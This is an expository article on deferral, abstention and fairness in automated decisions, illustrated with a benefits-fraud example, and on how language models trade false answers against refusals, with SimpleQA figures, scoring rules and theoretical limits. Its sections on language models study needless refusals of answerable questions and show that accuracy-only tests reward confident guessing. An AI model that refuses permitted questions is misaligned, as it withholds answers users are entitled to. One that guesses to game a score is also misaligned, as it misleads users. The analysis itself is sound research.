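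An accusation is equally reliable in both districts, and a fraud is equally likely to escape detection. But an honest claimant in South is more than twice as likely to face an accusation as one in the other district. No choice of thresholds can make all three rates equal unless the base rates are equal or the system makes no errors.

Chouldechova applied the identity to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In the data, 51% of black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants. If the PPV and the false negative rate were the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. These base rates may not match the true rates of reoffending, because reoffending is measured by arrests, and the police watch some communities more closely than others.

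An agency can choose which rate to equalise, but equalising it may not help anyone in the worse-off group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the threshold for the group with the lower base rate equalises the false positive rates at 26.9%, but only by accusing more innocent people in that group.

### Equalising the rates by deferring

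According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), Schreuder and Chzhen showed in 2021 that a system that must decide every case cannot always give all groups the same false positive and false negative rates. Abstention offers a way around this limit because the limit depends on each group's base rate among the cases the system decides, and the agency can change that rate by choosing which cases to defer.

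Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, give a construction for scores that are calibrated within each group:

1. Choose a target distribution of scores, using only scores that occur in every group.
2. In each group, defer a random share of the cases at each score, so that the remaining scores match the target.
3. Apply the same threshold to everyone who remains.

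Let *P*(*s*) be the share of a group with score *s*, *P*\*(*s*) the target share, and Δ the share of the group deferred in total. The probability of deferring a case with score *s* is

1 − (1 − Δ) · *P*\*(*s*)/*P*(*s*)

The smallest Δ that works is one minus the lowest value of *P*(*s*)/*P*\*(*s*). Because the scores are calibrated, equal score distributions also mean equal base rates among the decided cases.

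Suppose the claims from North and South have only three scores. The agency keeps the smaller of the two districts' numbers at each score and defers the rest:

| Score | Claims in North | Claims in South | Decided in each district | Deferred in North | Deferred in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
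| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 400 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system now has the same PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate in both districts. The deferral rates are also equal, at 40%, which is the total variation distance between the two distributions of scores. But 51% of honest claimants in North go to review, compared with 32% in South. Among fraudulent claimants, the shares are 13% in North and 48% in South.

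Alternatively, the agency could defer only claims from North. It would have to defer 500 of the 600 with a score of 0.1. Every error rate among decided cases would again be the same in both districts, but half the claimants in North would be waiting and none in South.

The equality also disappears once someone decides the deferred claims. The next table returns to the version with equal deferral rates and assumes a reviewer who never makes a mistake:

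| | Decided claims, either district | All claims, North | All claims, South |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 80.0% | 83.3% | 90.9% |
| False negative rate | 38.5% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| False positive rate | 11.8% | 5.7% | 8.0% |

Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that the whole pipeline cannot equalise all the rates, because the original base rates apply again once every case has a decision. They suggest people might still consider the process fair if the second stage never errs.

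The example partly supports that view. The pipeline makes 40 false accusations and misses 100 frauds in each district, and the rates differ only because the districts have different numbers of honest and fraudulent claimants. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes the related point that false positive rates can fall just because the denominator grows. If 200 obviously honest claimants joined South's queue, its false positive rate would fall from 8.0% to 5.7%, the same as North's, without anyone being better off.

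Canetti and colleagues tested the construction on COMPAS scores for 5,278 defendants from Broward County, Florida, of whom 3,175 were African-American and 2,103 Caucasian. Matching the distributions required many deferrals:

| Who is deferred | Share of all defendants deferred |
|---|---|
| Only African-Americans | about 36% |
| Only Caucasians | about 25% |
| An equal share of both | about 25% |

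Deferring only Caucasians meant deferring 67% of them. In all three versions, most deferrals had scores near the ends of the scale, where the tool was relatively certain. This is the opposite of Chow's rule, and it uses reviewers' time on cases where they can correct few errors. The method also treats people with the same score differently depending on their group, so an agency would need to know everyone's group and be willing to defend using that information.

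A less demanding version uses two thresholds for each group and defers the cases between them. It approximately equalised the PPV (the share of positive decisions that were right) and the equivalent share for negative decisions across groups, while deferring fewer than 20% of cases. However, Canetti and colleagues found that the resulting rule was much stricter for African-Americans than for Caucasians.

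### When review protects people and when it burdens them

According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), model predictions tend to be less certain for under-represented groups, so a confidence threshold will often send more of their cases to a person. Whether this is unfair depends on how review affects them. Review protects them if the person is more accurate than the system on those cases, and harms them otherwise.

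Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, measured how much accuracy varies between reviewers. They asked 170 online workers to judge whether Twitter posts were offensive and compared the answers with existing labels. A language model that identifies dialects had classified half the posts as African-American English. The workers' accuracy ranged from 38% to 98%.

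The workers' average accuracy was 76% on posts in African-American English and 78% on the rest, but individual workers often differed more between the two. Ninety-two did better on posts in other dialects, by 8.5 percentage points on average, and 75 did better on posts in African-American English, by 7.1 points. The risk of a mistake therefore depends partly on which worker receives the post. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each worker judged only 50 to 100 posts.

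In a simulation, Keswani and colleagues also tested what happens when most reviewers share a bias. They created 20 artificial reviewers, 15 of them less accurate on African-American English. The classifier alone was right on 96% of posts in that dialect, while randomly chosen committees of five reviewers were right on 85%, so review would mean more errors for people who write in it. The size of the loss depends on the biases the researchers built in, so the simulation illustrates the risk but doesn't estimate how common it is.

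Human judgement can also improve accuracy for every group, though not equally. When Keswani and colleagues trained a system to combine the real workers' answers with a classifier's, accuracy rose from 76% to 87% on posts in other dialects and from 80% to 83% on posts in African-American English. The standard errors are 3 to 5 points, so the smaller gain could be due to chance.

Delay is a burden even if the reviewer eventually decides correctly. Canetti and colleagues give the examples of a defendant who stays in jail until a further hearing and a poor applicant who needs a loan quickly, but they don't measure the harm. Error rates also leave out the harm to an honest claimant who waits a month for a benefit.

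### Equal guarantees with unequal results

Giving every group the same statistical guarantee does not ensure that people's decisions improve equally. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues tested this with 600 online participants in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024). A quarter had no help. The others saw sets of plausible answers from a model, most of them made by conformal prediction, before choosing an answer themselves. Each participant made 50 decisions in one of three tasks: recognising occupations from photographs, recognising them from short biographies, or recognising emotions in speech.

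Ordinary conformal prediction aimed to include the right answer in 90% of sets overall. A second version, known as equalised coverage, aimed for 90% in every group. ("Coverage" here means how often a set contains the right answer, not how many cases a system decides.) For each group, Cresswell and colleagues estimated how much the sets raised the odds of a correct decision. The table divides the effect for the group that benefited most by the effect for the group that benefited least, so 1 means equal benefit:

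| Task | Groups compared | Ordinary sets | Equalised coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations from photographs | age of the person shown | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupations from biographies | gender of the subject | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotions in speech | gender of the speaker | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equalised coverage made the benefits more unequal in every task. To reach 90% coverage in a group that is difficult for the model, the sets must include more possible answers, which makes them less useful. In the photograph task, the largest difference in average set size between age groups grew from 0.75 to 3.16 answers. The odds of a correct decision rose by 37% for photographs of younger people and fell by 9% for those of older people, though the fall was not statistically significant.

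The result is more convincing because it appeared in all three tasks. But the ratios are descriptive, and some effects within groups could be due to chance. Participants also decided every case themselves, so the experiment does not directly measure deferral.

In *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off*, Tasar (2025) examined how the same choice affects deferral by sending every case with two possible labels to a simulated reviewer. Setting the guarantee separately for each group widened the gap in deferral rates between groups on all six datasets. On census income data, for example, the gap between men and women grew from 5.1 to 12.9 percentage points. The study has not been peer reviewed. Its use of simulated reviewers does not affect this result, since the system chooses which cases to defer before anyone reviews them.

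### The table an auditor should ask for

An auditor needs each group's results at every stage, because a good figure at one stage can hide a bad one at another. The following table completes the example of the self-employed claimants. It uses the earlier reviewer, who made 90 errors on the 900 deferred claims, with an invented split between the groups and invented waiting times:

| | Self-employed | Everyone else | All |
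|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Frauds the system missed | 120 | 220 | 340 |
| Honest claimants the system accused | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Selective error rate | 15.1% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Deferral rate | 17.0% | 8.1% | 9.0% |
| Deferral rate among honest claimants | 12.2% | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| Frauds the reviewer missed | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Honest claimants the reviewer accused | 22 | 28 | 50 |
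| Reviewer's error rate | 20.0% | 7.7% | 10.0% |
| System's would-be error rate on the same claims | 14.7% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| Average wait for deferred claims | 30 days | 18 days | 20 days |
| Pipeline error rate | 15.9% | 3.2% | 4.5% |

Without deferral, the error rates were 15.0% for the self-employed and 5.9% for everyone else. Deferral has added 9 errors for the self-employed, who also wait longer, and removed 239 for everyone else. Only 170 of the deferred claims came from self-employed people, so the 95% interval for the reviewer's error rate on those claims is wide, at about 15% to 27%. The agency would need more cases to be sure that review makes results worse for the self-employed, but it already has reason to check how the reviewer handles their claims.

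## Counting refusals as errors: language models that can decline to answer

The benefits agency's system picks one of two labels, and a claim it leaves undecided can go to a reviewer. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, replies in words. A question about someone's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, and many factual questions have far more wrong answers. If the model declines to answer, there is often no reviewer to take over, so the user has to look elsewhere or go without an answer.

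A language model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or refuse. Researchers call a plausible but false answer a hallucination. A refusal is correct if the question has no answer, for example because it asks about a person who never existed. Refusing an answerable question is a mistake, although often a less harmful one than a false answer. The user loses most from such a refusal when the model would have answered correctly. These needless refusals correspond to the needless abstentions in the benefits example.

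SimpleQA, a widely used test of short factual questions, records refusals separately from wrong answers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a model should ideally give as many right answers and as few wrong ones as possible. These aims conflict when the model is unsure, so ranking two models requires deciding how much weight to give right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

### A scoring rule for declining

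Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a rule that depends on a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer is right with probability *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds *t* and decline otherwise. The rule is Chow's, with a loss of 1 − *t* for each abstention. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. At 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the 2025 paper misprints it as 2.

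Scoring by accuracy alone, the share of all questions answered correctly, sets the penalty for wrong answers to zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. A model that guesses the birthdays of 3,650 strangers will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and its accuracy will be higher than that of a model that declines to answer. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the guesses would lower its score by about 3,630 points.

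Kalai and colleagues prove that when answers are marked only right or wrong, declining to answer is never the best reply, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They also reviewed ten influential tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for declining. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so the tests favour models that guess.

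The proposal also differs from older penalties for wrong answers by stating the threshold in each question. If the threshold is hidden, models can't adapt to it, so one that declines often scores best under a high penalty and one that rarely declines scores best under a low penalty. A model that receives the threshold can adjust how often it declines, so one model can do best at every threshold.

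### Two models with similar accuracy

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the same research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among answers given | Score per 100 questions at a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | −51 |
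| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | −4 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Ranking it first is justified only if a wrong answer does less than about 4% as much harm as a right answer does good. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, neither model is worth using on these questions, because both score below the zero that a program would get by declining them all.

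o4-mini's small lead in accuracy seems to have come from guessing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that the newer model was more accurate than o4-mini once the questions included the scoring rules. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if o4-mini declined more often, since the two models differ in other ways too.

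### Four larger models and a consistency check

The 2026 paper also tests a simple way to reduce false answers. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer; otherwise the model declines. Kalai and colleagues tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models from 2025. They published each model's accuracy and its score at a penalty of 1. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers, and the remainder is the share of refusals:

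| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The shares of wrong answers and refusals could be off by about a percentage point because the published scores are rounded.

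The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models, but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5, which already declined a third of the questions. The check also removed right answers. With the check, Gemini 3 Pro declined 29 more of every 100 questions, which removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so about one in three of its new refusals was needless. For GPT-5, it was about one in five.

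Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. Under a penalty of 1, the check raised every score. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good (10/19). For GPT-5, the threshold is about a quarter (7/30).

Stating the penalty in the question helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 points per 100 questions, and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. The models also declined more often at higher stated thresholds, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

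The researchers used the models' default settings and did not equalise their costs, so the table does not rank the four models fairly. The models' developers have since released newer ones, whose rates may be quite different.

### How limited memory links false answers to refusals

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) argues that limited memory can prevent a model from answering only the questions it has learned the answers to and declining the rest, even if the training data contain no errors.

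One way to analyze these errors is to treat the model as a judge of statements. The set of plausible statements is huge, for example every possible pairing of a person with a phone number, and a small random selection is true. Training stores some information about the true ones, and the model must then accept or reject any statement from the set. Accepting a false statement corresponds to a hallucination, and rejecting a true one corresponds to forgetting a fact or needlessly refusing to state it.

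Let *a* be the share of false statements the model accepts and *m* the share of true statements it rejects. Guo and Li prove that, when true statements are very rare, the model must store at least this many bits of information for each fact:

(1 − *m*) · log₂((1 − *m*)/*a*) + *m* · log₂(*m*/(1 − *a*))

If the model accepts every true statement, *m* is zero and the formula reduces to log₂(1/*a*). Halving the share of false statements it accepts then takes one more bit per fact. Accepting only 1% of false statements takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and accepting 0.1% takes about 10.

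If the memory can't grow, the model has to reject more true statements instead. With 6.6 bits per fact, the formula gives the following best possible combinations:

| False statements accepted | True statements rejected |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 25% |
| 0.01% | 43% |
| 0.0001% | 62% |

This is the memory-error frontier. Raising the threshold for accepting a statement moves the model down the table, but no threshold gives a better combination than those on the frontier. The same limit applies if the model checks its answers in several steps, as long as it uses no outside information and ends by comparing a score with a threshold.

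A model that accepts only a small share of false statements can still accept a large number of them. There are about 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a model that accepted 1% of the wrong numbers for a given person would accept about 100 million. At 0.0001%, it would still accept about 10,000.

Guo and Li also study models that give a probability for each statement instead of a yes or no. They measure errors by log loss, a standard training penalty that grows steeply when a model is confident and wrong. The best use of limited memory is then to give every true statement the same high confidence, give a small share of false statements exactly that confidence, and give all other false statements a confidence of zero. Any threshold that removes the confident false statements therefore removes all the true ones too.

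### What the memory result assumes

The true statements in this model have no pattern, so learning some of them doesn't help with the others. Phone numbers are close to this, but capital cities, which texts repeat often, and the rules of grammar, which follow regular patterns, are not. Guo and Li also assume a closed world in which the training data contain every true statement and everything else counts as false. This makes the task easier than real question answering, where many facts are missing from the training data.

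Memory in the formula means only the information the model stores about these particular facts, which may be much less than its total size suggests. A model with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) also needs them for language and reasoning. Nobody knows how many bits a commercial model uses per fact about birthdays, for example, so the formula can't yet predict the model's error rates.

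In experiments, small models came close to the limit. Guo and Li trained models with about 9,000 to 33,000 parameters to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. The models' scores carried about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. Guo and Li then fine-tuned a model with about 2 billion parameters on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or real book numbers, and the excess was 14% to 22%. Some false statements received the same high confidence as true ones, as the theory predicts. The models only had to recognise statements, not answer questions or decline to answer them.

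Guo and Li find that a model needs unlimited memory to accept no false statements, unless it rejects every true one. Their result describes a limit in which the number of plausible statements grows without bound, so it is compatible with the program that Kalai and colleagues described in 2025, which never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and declines everything else. A database can store a ten-digit phone number exactly in only about 33 bits. The difficulty arises when a model has much less memory than that for each fact.

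### Questions no program can cover without error

A different limit applies to a program with unlimited memory. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers a program that may answer yes, answer no or decline when given a yes-or-no question in mathematics.

A formal theory of arithmetic is a set of axioms from which mathematicians can prove statements about whole numbers. The axioms prove some statements, disprove others and leave some unsettled. A classical theorem shows that a program that always replies cannot answer yes to every statement the axioms prove and no to every statement they disprove.

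Suppose a program is asked whether the theory proves a given statement, and it never answers wrongly. If it also answered for every statement that the theory settles, it would answer yes to all the provable statements and no to all the disprovable ones, which the theorem rules out. It must therefore decline some questions that have a definite answer, and infinitely many of them, because a programmer could add any finite number of missing answers by hand.

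Imamura points out that the theorem does not estimate how often language models hallucinate. It doesn't predict how often they refuse, either. There are infinitely many difficult questions, but they could still be a negligible share of the questions people ask. A program could avoid every false answer and decline one question in a million, or half of them, without contradicting the theorem. Imamura also notes that the obstacle disappears in simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication.

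The memory and computability results therefore have little in common beyond their subject. Guo and Li's limit applies to random facts and eases as memory grows, while Imamura's applies to certain mathematical questions and remains however much memory is added.

### Fewer false answers without a better model

A developer can always reduce false answers by making a model decline more often. Yona, Geva and Matias argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) that many claimed improvements do only this. They accept that models have become more accurate on factual questions, but attribute most of the gain to models learning more facts rather than getting better at telling which of their answers are right.

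Their argument depends on discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. A common measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is useless for telling them apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 in the studies of factual questions that Yona and colleagues reviewed.

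They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that is wrong on 25% of questions when it answers them all. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant giving up 52% of its right answers. If both error rates are shares of all questions, the model would give 36 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 59 refusals on 100 questions, losing 39 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28% of its right answers, and the loss would fall below 5% only at an AUROC of about 0.95 or higher.

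The consistency check on SimpleQA removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers and one-seventh of its right ones. The simulation cut errors further, by four-fifths, but it lost so many more right answers that the check probably separates right from wrong better than the simulated score did. The check takes more compute, because the model has to answer twice and then compare its answers.

Yona and colleagues recommend that researchers draw a utility-error curve for each method. The curve plots the model's error rate against how many of its right answers it still gives, with one point for each threshold. A new method is better if it keeps more right answers at the same error rate. A lower error rate at one threshold isn't enough to show this, because the old method might reach the same point by declining more often.

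Comparisons between models show a similar pattern. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests whether models invent explanations of things that don't exist. Among six main models, Gemma 3 did so in 73.3% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 7.3%. But the models that declined most often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones, so part of the difference between the models is a general tendency to decline.

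### A test with few answerable questions

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) reports both false answers and needless refusals for two ways of making models decline. One is an instruction to decline if the evidence is insufficient. The other is a gate, a separate program that blocks answers using a single score for how much they change when the model answers again, how much they change when the question is reworded, and how little the supplied text supports them.

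The test had 50 questions, each for three older OpenAI models. Ten questions came with enough information to answer them. For the other 40, the right reply was to decline, because the information was missing, was contradictory or did not contain the answer, in some cases despite pressure to answer anyway. The table gives the number of false answers, followed by the number of needless refusals:

| Method | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
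|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 25 and 0 | 19 and 0 | 15 and 0 |
| Instruction | 3 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Gate | 12 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 9 and 0 |
| Both | 2 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

The instruction accounts for most of the large drop in false answers. For GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, adding the gate to the instruction changed nothing. The gate's main weakness was contradictory sources. The two GPT-4o models often picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, so the gate let seven of those ten answers through.

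The figures on needless refusals are much weaker evidence. One refusal in ten answerable questions is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The choice of questions also favours caution. A program that declined all 50 would be right on 40 of them, or 80%, the same score as the gate with GPT-4o-mini. A second test had 100 questions, all of which the models were supposed to decline, so it couldn't detect needless refusals. A test with more answerable questions would give a much better estimate of how often the safeguards cause needless refusals.

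### Moving the curve

Yona and colleagues suspect that models may never perfectly separate their right answers from their wrong ones. They also discuss the opposite view, that models contain more information about whether an answer is true than current methods can extract. *PhantomBench* gives some support to this view. The models gave false replies in 33.4% of cases when asked what an invented concept meant, but in only 16.2% when asked whether the concept existed. They often had the information needed to decline but did not use it.

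A recent experiment shows that selecting answers better can improve the trade-off. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of deciding which answers to show when Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, answers trivia questions without looking anything up.

The simpler method prompts the model to say whether its own answer is true and turns the response into a probability, calibrated on 500 questions with known answers. The other method trains a selector, a modified copy of the model, on 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions to predict which answers are right. Both methods were then tested on the same answers to 2,000 new questions from the TriviaQA dataset, with confidence thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The table gives averages over the two thresholds and three training runs. The shares of right and wrong answers are calculated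 from the published coverage and error rates.

| | Simple filter | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 20.2% | 30.9% |
| Wrong among answers given | 23.0% | 14.5% |
| Right, share of all questions | 15.6% | 26.4% |
| Wrong, share of all questions | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Declined | 79.8% | 69.1% |

The selector let through about 70% more right answers, with almost the same number of wrong ones, because it ranked the answers better. Changing the threshold or recalibrating the existing scores could not have done this, since neither changes the order of the answers. The same model wrote the answers in both cases, so the gain did not come from learning more facts.

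The improvement did not carry over well to another dataset, NQ-Open. On 500 of its questions, the selector still beat the simple filter but scored worse than declining everything. Terven and colleagues had trained and calibrated the selector only on TriviaQA. They also tried using reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, to teach the answering model itself when to decline, but found no consistent gain. The automatic grading marks some valid answers as wrong because their wording differs from the reference answers. A partial check by people did not overturn the TriviaQA result.

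Retrieval lets a model look up documents before it answers. This avoids Guo and Li's limit, which applies to facts the model has to store in its own parameters, because an outside database can hold the facts instead. Kalai and colleagues (2025) cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations, but they add that accuracy-only scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search fails to find a clear answer.

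Retrieved documents can also mislead a model. In Hintsanen's test, GPT-4o-mini without a safeguard gave a definite answer to all ten questions whose sources contradicted each other. It also answered three of the ten questions whose supplied text was on topic but did not contain the answer. Yona and colleagues therefore argue that a model with a search tool still needs a reliable measure of its own uncertainty, to determine when to search and how far to trust what it finds.

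They also propose that models give doubtful answers with a clear warning instead of declining. This preserves right answers that a refusal would withhold. Under their proposal, a wrong answer with such a warning would no longer count as a hallucination, but it is still wrong, and the warning helps only if the user checks the answer. An evaluator should count how many answers with warnings are right and how many are wrong. Otherwise, a developer could reduce the hallucination rate just by adding "I'm not sure" to every reply.

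## Stating and testing a claim that errors are conserved

Several of the changes described so far only moved errors or relabelled them, so it is tempting to conclude that a pipeline can never remove errors. To check such a conservation principle, the benefits agency needs to know three things:

- the quantity that stays fixed, including its denominator
- the changes to the pipeline that leave it fixed
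- the assumptions, such as calibrated scores or an unchanged population

The statement "Errors are conserved" specifies none of these. A version the agency can check is that, if the classifier, the 10,000 claims and their true labels stay the same, the wrong answers the system issues and those it withholds add up to 680 under any rule for abstaining. This is the partition identity, and it is true. It would be false for issued answers alone, because abstaining on groups D and E cuts those errors to 360.

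### Four kinds of result

The results from earlier sections fall into four kinds:

| Result | Kind | What it fixes | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition identity | identity by counting | the system's wrong answers, issued plus withheld | a new classifier, different cases or different labels |
| Base-rate identity | identity by counting | the false positive rate, once the base rate, PPV and false negative rate are known | nothing, but deferral can change the base rate among decided cases |
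| Conformal identity | guarantee by calibration | the average share of cases whose label set lacks the true label | new cases that differ from the calibration cases |
| Chow's relation | relation along the best curve | the errors avoided by the last abstention at each threshold | wrong probabilities, or a rule that abstains in another order |
| Total variation bound | lower bound | the minimum of the two error rates plus the smaller abstention rate | scores that separate the classes better |
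| Memory-error frontier | lower bound | the fewest bits per fact for a given pair of error rates | facts that follow patterns, or documents outside the model |

An identity derived by counting holds exactly in every dataset, but a guarantee obtained by calibration holds only on average. If the guaranteed error level is 5%, finding that 530 of 10,000 label sets omit the true label would not contradict it.

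Under Chow's relation, the number of errors avoided per additional abstention changes along the curve, so errors and abstentions do not add up to a constant. A lower bound is an even weaker constraint, because it rules out results better than the bound but allows all worse ones.

Confusing these kinds leads to false claims that errors are conserved. Moving a threshold on fixed scores trades one type of error for the other, but the trade-off may be different with another set of scores.

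### Blackwell's theorem

In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) defined when one source of information is better than another, regardless of the costs of particular errors. An experiment, in his sense, is any source of information whose results have different probabilities depending on the truth. The agency's score is an experiment because frauds tend to score higher than honest claims.

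A decision problem consists of the possible actions and the loss from each action in each state of the world. For the agency, the actions might be to clear a claim, mark it as fraudulent or send it to a reviewer, and the two states are honest and fraudulent. Each rule for turning scores into actions has one expected loss on honest claims and another on fraudulent ones. Blackwell, following earlier work, calls one source more informative than another if, in every decision problem, rules using the first source can achieve every pair of expected losses that rules using the second can.

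His theorem, as *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) summarises it, is that one source is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem if and only if adding noise to the first can produce the second. The "if" part is easy to see, because anyone with the first source can add the noise and then act as if they had only the second. The "only if" part is harder. Blackwell proved it in 1951 for two states, which is enough for claims that are either honest or fraudulent.

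Suppose the agency starts to request a bank record for each of the 500 claims in group D, and the record splits the group in two:

| | Claims | Fraudulent | Honest | Best decision | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group D without the record | 500 | 200 | 300 | clear | 200 false negatives |
| New score of 0.1 | 250 | 25 | 225 | clear | 25 false negatives |
| New score of 0.7 | 250 | 175 | 75 | mark as fraudulent | 75 false positives |

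Expected errors in group D fall from 200 to 100. The new scores still average 0.4, and the agency could return to the old system by ignoring the record. Blackwell proved that whenever adding noise to a new source can reproduce the old one, the new source spreads the scores around their old values in this way. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) uses the standard name for this, a mean-preserving spread.

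These 100 errors have not moved to a reviewer or become abstentions. But the mix of errors changes if the agency keeps its threshold of 0.5. Across all claims, false negatives fall from 540 to 365, while false positives rise from 140 to 215.

The agency can reduce both kinds by also changing which claims it defers. The next table assumes 900 reviews and the earlier reviewer, who catches 80% of frauds and clears 85% of honest claims:

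| | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claims sent to the reviewer | all of D and E | all 650 claims scored 0.7, and 250 from C |
| False negatives | 436 | 416 |
| False positives | 83 | 79 |
| Total errors | 519 | 495 |

Both kinds of error fall while the number of reviews stays the same. This one example disproves the general law that total errors are constant. The record costs money and takes claimants' time, so someone could try to save the law by adding that money and time to the errors. They would have to decide in advance how much money or time counts as one error, because otherwise they could make any result fit the law.

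Blackwell's theorem implies only that the more informative source is at least as useful. If the agency decides every claim and accepts no more than 140 false positives, the record does not help it catch more frauds, because the claims with the new score of 0.7 are no more suspicious than those in group E. If it accepts 215 false positives, it can catch 635 frauds instead of 510.

Blackwell (1953) noted in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that with two states, all the ways of comparing sources are equivalent and depend only on the two kinds of error. The agency can therefore compare sources by their ROC curves, which plot the share of frauds caught against the share of honest claimants accused at every threshold. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) states that one source is more informative than another if its curve is at least as high everywhere. If the curves cross, neither source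 is better for every purpose.

The theorem also assumes that the agency uses the information as well as possible. A badly trained model, or a reviewer distracted by an extra document, could make more errors with the bank record than without it.

### When the claims, labels or reviewers change

A change outside the system can make errors seem to disappear or to turn into another kind.

The population may change. Suppose group C has 450 claims next month instead of 900. If the system decides every claim, it makes 590 errors instead of 680. If the agency also starts to abstain on group D that month, the system's errors fall to 390. In a before-and-after comparison, abstention would appear to remove 290 errors from the system's decisions, when it removed only 200.

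The definition of fraud may also change. Suppose the agency reclassifies 150 of the 1,000 frauds as honest mistakes. The system had cleared 100 of these and marked 50 as fraudulent, so false negatives fall from 540 to 440 and false positives rise from 140 to 190. The system's decisions are the same as before, but the agency seems to have traded missed frauds for false accusations. Meta's prevalence figures for 2025 had a similar problem.

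The partition identity covers only the system's answers, so it still holds if reviewers become less careful and the pipeline's total number of errors rises. Claiming that this total stays fixed therefore also requires an assumption about how reviewers behave, and measurements to test it.

### Schaffer's conservation law

Schaffer (1994) proved in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* that if a machine learning method does better than guessing in some situations, it must do equally worse than guessing in others. This result concerns accuracy on kinds of cases that were not in the training data.

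Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the idea with a bowl of oatmeal. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether their breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous days. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty. Whatever method the person uses, the results are:

| Wrong predictions out of three | Number of sequences |
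|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |

If all eight sequences count equally, the average error rate is one half, both for a method that expects the past to continue and for one that expects the opposite.

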